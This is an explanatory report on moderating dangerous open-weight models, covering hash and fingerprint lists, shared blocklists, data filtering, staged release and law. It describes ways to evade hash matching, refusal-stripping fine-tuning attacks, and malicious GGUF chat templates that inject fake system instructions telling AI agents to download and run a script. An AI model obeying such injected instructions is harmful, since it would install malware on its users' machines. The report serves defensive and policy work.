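A file hash is the simplest identifier. It takes almost no computation and practically never matches the wrong file. It also works well against people who want to preserve a model. The archivists who saved Civitai's deleted models kept the files intact, so a reporter could find over 5,000 of them by hash.

Hashes work badly against people who want to evade a ban, and adapters show how little effort that takes. An adapter typically stores its changes as two small tables of numbers, A and B, which the software multiplies together and adds to the base model:

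changed weights = original weights + B × A

If somebody doubles every number in B and halves every number in A, their product and the pictures stay the same, but the file's hash changes. Compressing a model also changes its hash, and a list would need separate entries for all 73 repackaged copies of the model that Venice commissioned.

A hub could instead use the parent models that uploaders declare, and extend a listing from a parent to its descendants. Makers of image adapters usually name the base model, since an adapter only works with the right one. In Wang and colleagues' collection, 92% of entries do so. But this narrows the search very little, because three families of base models account for nearly three-quarters of the collection.

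The family trees of language models have more gaps. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the pages of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Many makers train a model on text generated by another model but rarely disclose this in any standard form. An uploader can also hide a model's origin by naming a false parent.

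Even an incomplete tree can reveal uncensored language models that aren't described as such, as Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. One model's page had no information about safeguards but listed a training dataset called toxic-dpo, which is known to contain harmful material. The researchers used such clues to build a graph linking each model or dataset to those it came from by further training, merging, compression or copying. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 171 datasets as either censored or uncensored, and trained a program to spread the labels along the links.

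The program classified 11,598 of the 17,104 models in the graph as uncensored. Lin and colleagues tested 84 of these at random, and all 84 were uncensored. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be as high as 3.5%, or about 400 models. That is still a good result for a method that doesn't run the models. The test doesn't show how many uncensored models the program missed. About a third of the models it classified as uncensored had also spread to five other platforms.

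The problem is that "uncensored" here covers any model without safeguards, including some that never had any. The most popular model on the list, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model that Mistral AI released for others to build on. A hub that blocked everything the program found would remove a model that much legitimate work depends on. The method is better suited to choosing which models a person should review.

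Lin and colleagues ruled out testing every model directly because Hugging Face had 700,000 language models in June 2024, each taking at least ten minutes to install. At that rate, installing them all would take about 13 years on one machine, or five days on a thousand. A hub owned by Nvidia could run that many machines, although a university team could not. The largest models would still need expensive machines, and the tests themselves would take longer.

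A fingerprint tries to recognise a model from its weights or behaviour, whatever its page says. The simplest kind lines up the weights of two models and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

similarity = (sum of the products of matching weights) ÷ (length of the first set × length of the second)

The length of a set of weights is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose three weights are 0.31, −0.87 and 0.42, and compression rounds them to 0.3, −0.9 and 0.4. The hash changes completely, but the cosine similarity between the original and rounded weights is 0.999. Two large models trained separately would usually score close to zero. For adapters, the comparison should use the product B × A, which stays the same if someone doubles one matrix and halves the other.

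Someone evading the list can defeat this simple version by shuffling a model's internal units, which changes the order of the weights without affecting the answers. A reliable fingerprint has to allow for that, and for merged models that resemble several parents. Computing it also requires reading the weights, which takes time. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 repositories on Hugging Face use GGUF, a popular format for running language models at home, and together hold 2.56 petabytes. Reading all of it at a gigabyte a second would take one machine about a month, or 30 machines about a day, which is feasible for a hub but not for a volunteer.

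A match on weights also shows only a model's ancestry. A version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed would resemble the original very closely, but so would a version trained to write better poetry. To tell them apart, a hub would have to send each one a few dozen harmful requests and count the refusals.

A hash match is reliable enough for a hub to block a model automatically. Declared trees and fingerprints help find altered copies, but a person or a further test should confirm each match before the hub removes the model.

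### Deciding what goes on the list

Counting removals, as Tier-0 counts blocks, would work poorly for models. Only seven of the hubs Wang and colleagues studied have published rules, and a hub can remove only the models it hosts, so even the worst adapter might get only one or two removals. The removals would not be independent either, because SeaArt took most of its entries from Civitai and might copy Civitai's removals too.

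Counting policies instead of removals gives strange results. Five of the seven hubs have a rule on minors in sexual contexts, the same number have one on political misinformation, and more restrict intellectual property infringement. A list based on agreement between hubs would therefore rank child sexual abuse below intellectual property infringement and level with political misinformation.

It makes more sense to set an entry rule for each kind of harm and to accept one confirmation from someone qualified. This is closer to FediNuke, whose maintainer picks entries by judgment, than to Tier-0. Each entry should include the name of whoever confirmed it and a reason from a fixed set. Fediseer's tagged statements already work this way for servers.

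Evidence against a model could be better than evidence against a server. Fediverse moderators keep screenshots and links, which show what somebody did once. An image model can produce the same output again, so a hub could record the model file's hash, the prompt and the settings, and another hub could run the same test. Civitai already has a similar requirement that anyone reporting a model show that it made the offending picture. Civitai received 13,156 reports of models breaking its child-safety rules and removed 282 models as capable of making material that breaks them, or one for every 47 reports. Many reports were presumably duplicates, but a list that accepted unchecked complaints would still contain many mistakes.

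Nobody can share this kind of evidence for child abuse models, because making the images can be a crime even for testing. Thorn wants partnerships with governments so that specialists can test models lawfully. Until then, hubs have to trust the specialists' verdict, as they do with lists of known images.

Any list of files will miss some harm. Wang and colleagues describe ClawFans, an open-source program for sexual role-play that combines a language model whose refusals have been removed with an image model for adult anime. One of its characters is a 17-year-old girl. Each model has other uses, and the program is alarming because of how its developer used them together.

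All this checking needs paid staff, and the shared scanner that IFTAS built for the fediverse shut down for lack of money. Civitai says that moderation tools have taken up about a quarter of its development time and nearly a fifth of its payroll over a year. Sharing the results would at least save other hubs from repeating the work.

### Labels, gates and refusals

Mastodon administrators can limit a server instead of suspending it, and a shared list of models needs a similar range of responses. The table shows how a list could match the response to the reason for listing a model.

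| Reason for the entry | Who could confirm it | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Built for child abuse imagery | A specialist body such as Thorn | Refuse to host or run |
| Contains malware | A security researcher whose findings others can reproduce | Refuse to host, and warn people who downloaded it |
| Makes sexual images of a real person without consent | A hub, after a complaint from that person or their representative | Refuse to host or run |
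| Refusals removed from a strong model | A hub or an independent tester | Gate, with a third party deciding who gets in |
| Refusals removed from a weak model | The uploader's own description | Label |

These would be suggestions, and each hub would choose its own response. When sources disagreed about how severely to treat a server, Oliphant's merged blocklists applied the mildest treatment. That default is sensible for the last two rows, where a mistake would mostly hurt legitimate users, but poor for the first.

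Inference providers need the list as much as hubs do, because they can stop a model from running. Of the entries that Wang and colleagues matched to providers' models, 97% came from Civitai or CivArchive. They found the matches by searching for names and identifiers, so a provider could check its models against a list of removals in the same way. Civitai's notices would directly cover up to 59% of those models. CivArchive is unlikely to send notices, but it records which hub each entry came from, and a provider could use that record to look up the rest.

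A maker whose model is wrongly listed needs a way to appeal, which The Bad Space and IFTAS already offer servers. Makers can also repair a listed model. Civitai removed 282 models as capable of producing child abuse imagery, and 15 returned after somebody added protections. A list of hashes can keep the entry for the old file, because the repaired file has a new hash, but a repaired model would still match a fingerprint and would need an exemption.

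Entries should expire at different rates. A fediverse server can improve under a new administrator, but a file built for child abuse cannot, so its hash can stay on the list permanently unless the entry was a mistake. A web address is less stable, because an uploader can replace the file behind it at any time. Entries for strong refusal-stripped models need a review date. Open-weight models are improving quickly, and a gate on last year's model protects nobody once people can freely download a better one that answers the same requests.

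Subscribers also have to receive corrections to the list. A hub that downloaded it only once would keep refusing models that had since been removed, as happens with servers that download Tier-0 only once.

### Five files among three million

Malware is the easiest case for a shared list because hubs, developers and users all want it removed, and nobody defends it on free-expression grounds.

On 26 November 2026, the security researcher Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). These had 2,428 downloads by the next day, and Faisal reports 2,807 by the day after that. Düzgün's own text makes clear that "victims" in the title is an overstatement, because one person can download a file repeatedly and a download doesn't mean an infection.

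All five exploited the chat template, a small program inside the file that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. The template can add instructions that never appear on the user's screen. In two of the files, the uploader had also hidden a Windows trojan after the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model does not read. The template made the model begin each answer with a line of code that would start the trojan if the user ran it. The other three targeted AI agents. When a message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script.

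Hugging Face disabled all five, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found a copy of one on Ollama on 29 November, with 173 downloads. KIberblick could identify it without downloading the model because the file's hash in Ollama's public record was identical to the one Düzgün had published two days earlier. Ollama could have run the same check automatically on the day the hashes came out.

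A fingerprint of the weights would have found nothing wrong in this case, because the malicious parts were in the template and the space after the weights. Hashes would have been difficult to use because the files changed. The uploader first published the two trojan files with a clean template, then added the trigger between two and four days later. Each edit produced a new hash, and early downloads contain the trojan without the trigger, so a complete hash list would need an entry for every version.

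Somebody still has to find the malware in the first place, and rare targets make that hard. Suppose a detector catches all five malicious repositories but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

false alarms = 0.001 × 3,273,384 ≈ 3,270

| What the detector scans | Harmless repositories | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every repository | 3,273,384 | about 3,270 | 0.15%, or 1 in 656 |
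| GGUF repositories only | 226,305 | about 226 | 2.2%, or 1 in 46 |

At ten minutes per alarm, one person would need about 14 weeks to check the alarms in the first case and one week in the second. Limiting the scan to the format at risk therefore greatly reduces the work, although most alarms are still false.

The 0.1% is invented, and some real scanners flag a far larger share of models. The Next Web (2026) reports that the security firm Protect AI examined over four million models and found "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700, or about 1.3%. That figure includes both real threats and models that are only suspicious, so it isn't a false-alarm rate, but a hub could hardly remove all 51,700 models because of a scan like this.

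Hugging Face has also hosted malware beyond the five. Two days before Düzgün's scan, the company disabled 13 malicious repositories that used a different method, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). In May, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) described an imitation of an OpenAI release that had over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. Even with 50 malicious repositories to find, more than 98% of the alarms in the first row would be false.

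With a shared list, people have to do this sorting only once. After a researcher has confirmed that a file is dangerous, other hubs can match its hash with practically no false alarms. But KIberblick points out that a familiar hash shows only that nobody has changed a file, not that the file was safe to begin with. A model's absence from the list would be even weaker evidence of safety.

### Advertising, sabotage and conflicting laws

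A public list of dangerous models would also help people who want those models find them. This hardly matters for refusal-stripped models, because their makers already advertise them. Malware entries can also be public, since a warning about a trojan won't make anyone want to download it. Such warnings might even put some people off downloading unfamiliar refusal-stripped models, since all five of Düzgün's malicious files were disguised as such models.

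The objection is much stronger for abuse models. A hash doesn't reveal where a file is, but somebody with an index of archived models can look it up, as the reporter did with Civitai's deleted models. These entries should therefore stay private. A hub would submit the hash of a new upload and receive a yes or no. Secrecy would be easier to maintain than it is for image hashes on the fediverse, because the organisation running the list would have to vet dozens of hubs and providers instead of 24,000 servers. An uploader could still learn that a file is on the list when a hub rejects it, and then alter the file.

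It is harder to hold the list's operator to account for private entries, and Tier-0 has the same problem because its sources are secret. The operator could publish the number of entries for each reason and tell makers when their model is on the list. An outside auditor could then check a sample of the entries.

People would also try to use the list to harm others, as some already do with moderation. Wang and colleagues found four developers who had pasted 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases, unrelated to the models, into the descriptions of 12 models. The developers wanted to be able to trace anyone who copied their work, but the phrases might also cause a hub with strict political moderation to remove a copy automatically. A developer could similarly report a competitor's harmless model to a shared list, where a false entry would do more damage because many hubs would act on it. Requiring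 a test that others can repeat would stop the crudest attempts.

Large companies have their own interests. Nvidia, for example, would have an obvious conflict of interest if it controlled a list that could remove other companies' models everywhere, because it is buying Hugging Face and also publishes models. Ten of the 500 most-downloaded models in Chae and colleagues' study use its licence. Fingerprints make control of the list matter more, because an entry that extends to a model's descendants could remove thousands of models at once. Wang and colleagues' collection alone has 7,917 entries built on Illustrious, a single family of image models. An independent body should run the list, and an entry for a base model should never extend to its descendants automatically.

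Pressure from governments could be harder to resist. The five hubs with rules on political misinformation include LiblibAI and ModelScope, which are Chinese, and a government could press such a hub to list models that mock its leaders. Civitai and Hugging Face have no such rule. If every entry includes a reason, they could ignore entries about political misinformation and still accept those about malware. Leaving political speech out of the list altogether would be safer, because if one government can use the category, others will try to use it too.

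Hubs under different laws would disagree about much else, including drawings of minors and adult pornography. Lantern handles such differences by letting each company investigate and decide for itself. A shared list of models could do the same, and could let hubs subscribe only to models listed for certain reasons. Common definitions would help, and Thorn is working on some through the IEEE, an engineering standards body. In September 2025, an IEEE working group voted to send a draft standard on child safety in AI to ballot.

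Some sites will refuse to subscribe to any list, and CivArchive's operators would presumably ignore a removal notice. But CivArchive stores many of its files on Hugging Face, so getting Hugging Face to join matters more than getting every small archive to join.

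## Controls before release and in law

A shared list can deal only with models already published. The developer can act before publication, which nobody on the fediverse can really do, because an administrator first sees a post after its author has sent it. Governments can also impose legal requirements on hubs and users who would never join a list.

### Leaving knowledge out

Training a model to refuse requests about a dangerous subject does not remove what it has already learned about that subject, so removing the refusals takes little work. Developers can also filter documents about the subject out of the text used for initial training, which is the source of most of a model's knowledge. Anyone who wants the filtered model to have that knowledge then has to train it on the missing material.

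In the main experiment, reported in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some of the models, they first removed text related to biological weapons. Software searched every document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and kept the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two of them. The strictest version discarded the rest. A gentler version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep those that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

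The researchers then gave the models a multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the standard test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, where a model never sees the options side by side, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

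O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the effect of filtering would last by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this, over ten times as many as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid the protections applied after training, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the removed material.

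In money, 10,000 steps is not much. O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two processors. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, take this as the total for four runs and assume a price of $5 an hour for each processor:

cost of one attack = 17 × 2 ÷ 4 × $5 ≈ $43

They round it up to $50. If the 17 hours were for a single run, it would still cost only $170.

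Finding suitable text could be a bigger obstacle. The dataset and test questions used in these attacks come from a collection that cost over $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues expect genuinely dangerous material to be harder to collect, though they say nobody knows how good that material would have to be. But once one person has restored the missing knowledge and uploaded the resulting model, anyone can download it for free.

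### Finer filters and their limits

Rathi and Radford (2026) later made filtering more precise in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model given one seven-thousandth as much training. Removing whole documents only reduced the model to the level of one given about one-thirtieth as much training. Removing words and phrases also did less damage to the model's ability in biology, which they wanted to keep. Both kinds of filter were more effective on larger models.

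The results for specialised biological models are less encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict how proteins behave. Larger models lost more of their ability with viruses, as in the medical experiment, but fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored it. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, this cost at most about $80. It took three to six times as much computing as for a model with 650 million weights, so size made the ability harder to restore, but doing so was still very cheap. The missing proteins came from a public database, so an attacker would not have had to collect any data.

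*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to avoid a choice between safety and usefulness. The researchers gave a model a small extra module for each sensitive subject and trained it so that most of what it learned about virology, for example, was stored in the virology module. A developer could delete that module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for vetted researchers. In tests on models with up to 5 billion weights, deleting a module worked nearly as well as filtering the training data. But the fine-tuning attack in these tests used only about half a million tokens, a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, so the tests are weak evidence that the method would stop a determined attacker.

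Without such modules, filtering removes some useful knowledge. The strict blocklist removed about 8% of all documents, many of them harmless, and developing a vaccine requires much of the same virology as developing a weapon. The problem is worse in computing, where a model trained on neither network attack nor network defense would program poorly, and Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate the two.

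A filtered model can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer, and AI agents that search the web routinely retrieve such passages. The researchers point out that a person could run the same search without a model. In their tests, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, prevented models from using the supplied passages. None of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

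Filtering training data is most promising against harms that depend on specialised knowledge, but most derivatives on the hubs don't depend on it. Removing toxic text doesn't reliably stop a model from being toxic, because writing insults takes no expertise. Filtering would also do little against adapters that imitate a real woman, because whoever makes the adapter supplies the photographs.

### Refusals that survive tampering

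Developers would also like to train refusals that people cannot remove, but so far they have not managed it. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with special defences, against nine attacks, trying 40 settings for each attack. It scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. Under the worst attack, all 21 models had harmfulness scores above 0.74.

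Most of these models were small, but there is little sign that anyone has solved the problem for large ones. Casper and colleagues note that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of steps of fine-tuning, while outside testers find that the best defences withstand several hundred. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can also undo methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge.

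### Releasing a model in stages

A developer who can't make a model tamper-proof can still delay publishing it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts models into those that are safe to publish, those that need a restricted or gradual release, and those that the developer should hold back. The paper comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the company that makes the GLM models. It recommends that developers judge a model by the worst that a well-resourced group could turn it into, because that group's version may spread to everyone else. Few developers do this, and when Casper and colleagues wrote, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported such a test before release.

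Z.AI gives GLM-5.3, from August 2026, as an example of staged release. Because the model could be used in attacks, selected security partners tested it first under controlled conditions. Z.AI then widened access while keeping the weights on its own computers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

At each stage before the last, Z.AI could have stopped the release or changed the model, and the partners had time to look for weaknesses that attackers might exploit. After the last stage, GLM-5.3 was as exposed as any other open-weight model. By early October, Hugging Face was taking down a derivative made for offensive hacking, while others were still online. A staged release therefore gives defenders time, and its value depends on how they use it.

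One common way to decide when to hold a model back is to ask how much harm its release would add, given the models and tools people already have. This is sensible for a single model, and it spares developers from withholding something anyone can get elsewhere. But Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk add up. If each developer compares its new model with the last one published, every step can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing.

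### Licences and usage policies

Developers who publish a model can attach conditions to its use. Meta's usage policy for its Llama models, for example, forbids using them for weapons, malware or the exploitation of children. Chae and colleagues found that only 21.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had a usage policy, although 85% had an explicit licence.

A model's licence often undercuts its developer's usage policy. More than three-fifths of the 500 models use permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights to use, change and share a model for any purpose. Alibaba's Qwen models make up nearly a fifth of the total, and most use Apache 2.0. Alibaba also has a usage policy for them, but neither the model pages nor the licence mentions it, so users may not learn that it exists.

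Chae and colleagues doubt that many of these policies would hold up in court. American judges have been reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to, without giving people proper notice of them. These licences also rely on copyright, which requires a human author, so model weights may not qualify. Even a developer with a sound legal case would struggle to find out who was breaking the terms on a home computer. People who upload a derivative also don't reliably copy the original's conditions, so restrictions tend to disappear.

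Mastodon's lawyers got Gab to update its published source code by sending one letter. That case was easier because Gab was a known company running a public website, and the licence required it only to share code.

Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that records where a model came from and how it behaved in tests, along with standard usage policies and licences written for open-weight models. These would mainly help companies that want to follow the rules, but they would also give a hub clearer grounds for removing a derivative model.

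### What the law covers

Laws can bind people without their agreement. Some of the main laws apply to developers, others to people who make or possess abusive tools, and others to sites that host the resulting images.

| Law | Who is bound | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Developers who offer a model in the EU, wherever they are based, and some people who modify one | Duties began in August 2025 |
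| EU AI Act, ban on tools for sexual imagery of children or of people who have not consented | Suppliers and users of such AI systems | Negotiators agreed it in May 2026, to apply from 2 December 2026 |
| UK Crime and Policing Act | Anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies an AI tool made for child abuse images | Proposed in February 2025, passed in 2026 |
| US Take It Down Act | People who publish intimate images without consent, and platforms that host them | Signed in May 2025; platforms' removal duty began in May 2026 |
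| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 |

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", normally the original developer. Providers of the most powerful models must test them, report serious incidents and protect them against attack, even if they publish the weights. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

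Somebody who modifies a model becomes a provider too if the change significantly alters what it can do or the risks it poses. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give a rule of thumb for this: the modification must use more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Very few of the derivatives on hubs come close. For a model of a given size, computing power rises roughly in line with the number of tokens, so the attack by O'Brien and colleagues used about

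305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.06%

of the original amount, or a six-hundredth of what the rule of thumb requires. There is a good reason for a high threshold, since a hobbyist who teaches a model Welsh shouldn't have the duties of a large company. But computing power is a poor measure of danger when the cheapest changes include the removal of every refusal.

The newer EU ban targets abuse directly, regardless of computing power. It covers AI systems, which plainly include a browser tool that undresses people in photographs. It is less certain whether the ban covers an adapter that does nothing until someone loads it with another model, and the ban is too recent for any court to have settled the question.

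The UK offence fits adapters better because it applies to the tool itself, so a prosecutor doesn't need to find images the tool has made. It carries up to five years in prison. It covers only tools made or adapted for child abuse images, so it doesn't apply to a general image model that somebody could misuse. The government also added a scheme that lets authorised bodies test whether models can produce such images, the kind of arrangement Thorn has been asking for.

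In the United States, the Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request from the person shown. It covers pictures and videos but not the models that generate them, so a woman could have a sample image removed from a model's page while the model stayed up. California's law concerns the disclosure of severe risks by the largest developers and would apply to hardly any makers of derivative models.

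### The American argument over open weights

In 2026 the US government considered going further, mainly because Chinese open-weight models had been catching up with American ones at much lower prices. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which cites Axios, officials discussed limits on government purchasing, cybersecurity warnings and other pressure short of a ban. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, which would have cut off American access to their technology without a licence.

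Supporters of restrictions accuse Chinese developers of breaking export controls and of copying American models through distillation, training a model on another model's answers. They also worry about China's growing influence over AI. Security is part of their case, but a ban based on nationality would be a poorly targeted response to dangerous derivatives, because people remove refusals from American and French models too.

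On the other side, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and others signed an open letter against "premature restrictions". *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) describes the letter as a warning that such rules would weaken competition and push more users towards Chinese AI. That is a reasonable objection to restricting American models, but a weak one to a measure that restricts only Chinese models. Nvidia has an interest in the outcome, as it sells chips to people who run open-weight models and is buying Hugging Face.

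Nearly 200 smaller companies objected to losing access to the Chinese models. TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI* quotes Suhail Doshi, who founded their association, as saying that "there'll be hundreds of companies that instantly die." This is a lobbyist's forecast, but a startup that built its product on a cheap Chinese model would certainly face higher costs without it. The association also argued that banning downloads would not stop the models from spreading, which is hard to dispute now that so many copies exist.

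Both sides drew on the July attack on Hugging Face, whose staff had turned to GLM-5.2 after American models refused to help. In TechRadar's account, Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, argued that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers keep capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at Robert W. Baird, thought companies should keep their safeguards and get better at deciding whom to trust. These views are compatible, because defenders need a capable model in an emergency, which could be an open-weight model or a closed one whose provider can verify them quickly.

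So far the US government has mostly held back from imposing controls. On 4 August the White House showed AI companies a framework for testing advanced models before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that submission is voluntary and covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. American open-weight models are exempt for now, though the government may include them if their abilities jump. The exemption is odd from a safety point of view, since developers can withdraw a closed model after release but not an open-weight one. It makes more sense if the government is mainly worried about whichever models are strongest today.

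According to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, by mid-October no Chinese open-weight developer had been put on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou describes a narrower response of purchasing bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American competitors. A purchasing ban keeps a model out of government offices but does not affect a criminal who runs the model at home.

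### Models released and hosted abroad

No country can recall a model from other people's computers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. For dangerous derivatives, the most likely chokepoints are companies that need something from the jurisdiction making the rule. An inference provider with American customers has to obey American law wherever the model was made. The EU can put pressure on a foreign hub that wants European business, much as payment processors pressured Civitai. An archive run by anonymous volunteers may not need anything from the US or the EU, so this kind of pressure may not work on it.

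Possession offences, by contrast, apply to whoever has the file, wherever it was hosted. If someone in Manchester downloads an adapter made to generate child abuse images from a site abroad, the UK police can act without the site's help. They first have to find out about it, which is difficult when the person runs the model offline. Few governments would want to extend such an offence to language models whose refusals have been removed, because security testers and novelists also keep them.

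Putting Chinese developers on the Entity List would leave existing copies of their models in place, including those on American machines. It might also make it harder for American hubs to cooperate with these developers. Some of the most capable refusal-stripped models derive from Chinese ones, so the hubs have good reason to exchange test results and removal notices with the original developers.

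## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

National laws reach only some of the people who make, host and run dangerous models, so many decisions still fall to whoever operates a hosting site. The same is true of the fediverse, and the comparison holds fairly well for how sites reach their decisions. It holds less well for what those decisions achieve, because people use models differently from posts, and those harmed by a model have often never visited the site that hosts it.

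### What servers and hubs have in common

Rozenshtein calls the fediverse's arrangement "content-moderation subsidiarity", meaning that each decision belongs to the smallest unit able to make it. No higher body can overrule a server's administrator, and the same is true of model hubs. When Civitai banned models of real people and Hugging Face kept copies of them, nobody had the authority to make both follow one rule.

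Federated servers and model-hosting sites also both rely on others' findings, shared as blocklists or as hashes of malicious files. Both are short of moderators, though Hugging Face could afford to hire more and most volunteer-run servers can't. Anyone who cuts off the largest sites, such as mastodon.social or Hugging Face, loses a lot.

People also move to laxer places when a site tightens its rules. A troll whose server everyone blocks can open another, and models turn up in archives after hubs delete them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) covers 41 days on 4chan's Adult Requests board, where users post photographs of people and ask others to make sexual images of them. The study collected links to 1,451 models whose publishers described them as sexual, and 98.7% of these came through a single archive, which the paper does not name. The people making the images were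 therefore using the archive, which a count of surviving files can't show. Nearly all the models shared through it had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai, and 63.0% had disappeared from their original site at least once.

### Threats that no single site can see

Some threats, such as spam, fake accounts and coordinated campaigns, defeat independent sites even when every site is well run. Roth and Lai (2024) call these collective security risks in *Securing Federated Platforms*. They compared the moderation tools of twelve platforms and held group interviews with 32 people, 13 of whom developed, ran or moderated federated platforms.

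Suppose someone opens 20 fake accounts on each of the ten largest Mastodon servers. Each administrator sees 20 accounts among thousands, with nothing to connect them to the other 180. Twitter could search all its accounts for unusual patterns, but nobody holds the data for the whole fediverse. Defederation doesn't help, because the accounts are on ordinary servers that few people want to block.

Most of the developers and administrators accepted that better moderation would need some centralisation, though they disagreed about its form. Roth and Lai would rather centralise particular jobs than servers. They recommend a common institution that would pool data and maintain shared tools, with independent researchers checking its work. Rozenshtein thinks the cost of fighting spam could instead push users onto a few large servers, as happened with email.

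Their argument applies quite well to model hubs. Wang and colleagues found 40 entries on LiblibAI and Shakker that used pornographic and deepfake models to advertise a service for mass-producing social media accounts. The entries had contact details in common, including WeChat identifiers, but each hub's own records would have shown only part of the group.

Nineteen of the 32 people interviewed were researchers, who may be keener on new institutions than the average volunteer. Roth and Lai also want the common body to handle security threats separately from other disputes about content, so that people don't see it as a censor. This is a reason for hubs to start a shared list with malware and models that generate child abuse material, and to leave adult content to each site.

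### Cutting off posts and removing files

When one server blocks another, it interrupts a continuing exchange of posts, and Colglazier and colleagues found that people on the blocked side then posted less. A model hub can't cut off someone who has already downloaded a model in the same way, because that person needs no further contact with the hub.

The difference is smaller for models that run on a company's computers, because the company can refuse each request. A hub also has some influence over people who want the newest models, because they have to return for each improved version. If the hub consistently refuses to host dangerous derivatives, those people are left with older versions unless they look elsewhere.

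### Victims outside the site

Administrators who block a server are mostly protecting their own members, who can thank them, complain or leave. But a person harmed by a model may never have heard of the hub that hosts it.

Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 sexual images and videos, of which 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities. That share is approximate because the software that sorted them was 88% accurate in a test on 100 images. Requests for pictures of non-celebrities outnumbered requests for celebrities by nearly three to one. Some requesters wanted pictures of people they knew, and current tools can make one from a single photograph.

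One of the best arguments for leaving moderation to each site is weaker for open-weight models, because they can harm people who don't use them. Rozenshtein defends the fediverse because it lets people speak while others choose not to listen. But a woman can't avoid a model that makes fake nude images of her by choosing a different hub. She also can't put pressure on the hub by threatening to leave, as users who want the model can. A hub that answers only to its users will therefore tend to protect her too little, which helps explain why so much of the pressure has had to come from card companies and legislators.

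The fediverse has the same problem with photographs of child abuse, because the child doesn't belong to any server involved. Administrators already make an exception for that material, and models built for abuse are closer to that case than to a dispute over whether to block Threads.

### Judging a model before running it

A moderator can read most posts in seconds, but a model's page may reveal very little about what the model does. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) reports that, of 63,288 image adapters on a large hub, fewer than a quarter had records with detailed information about their training. Another 45% came from a program that records only the base model, the length of training and one trigger word, which a user types to activate what the adapter has learned. The researchers therefore looked for clues in the weights. Checking the weights also has a legal advantage,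 because nobody has to generate an illegal image.

A hub that runs a model to test it has to decide which prompts to use. When Wang and colleagues added the makers' trigger words to their test prompts, the average harmfulness score rose only from 3.42 to 3.49 out of 5. A tester who doesn't know the trigger words would therefore get a similar average score, but might miss an adapter that reproduces a person's face only when the prompt includes a particular word.

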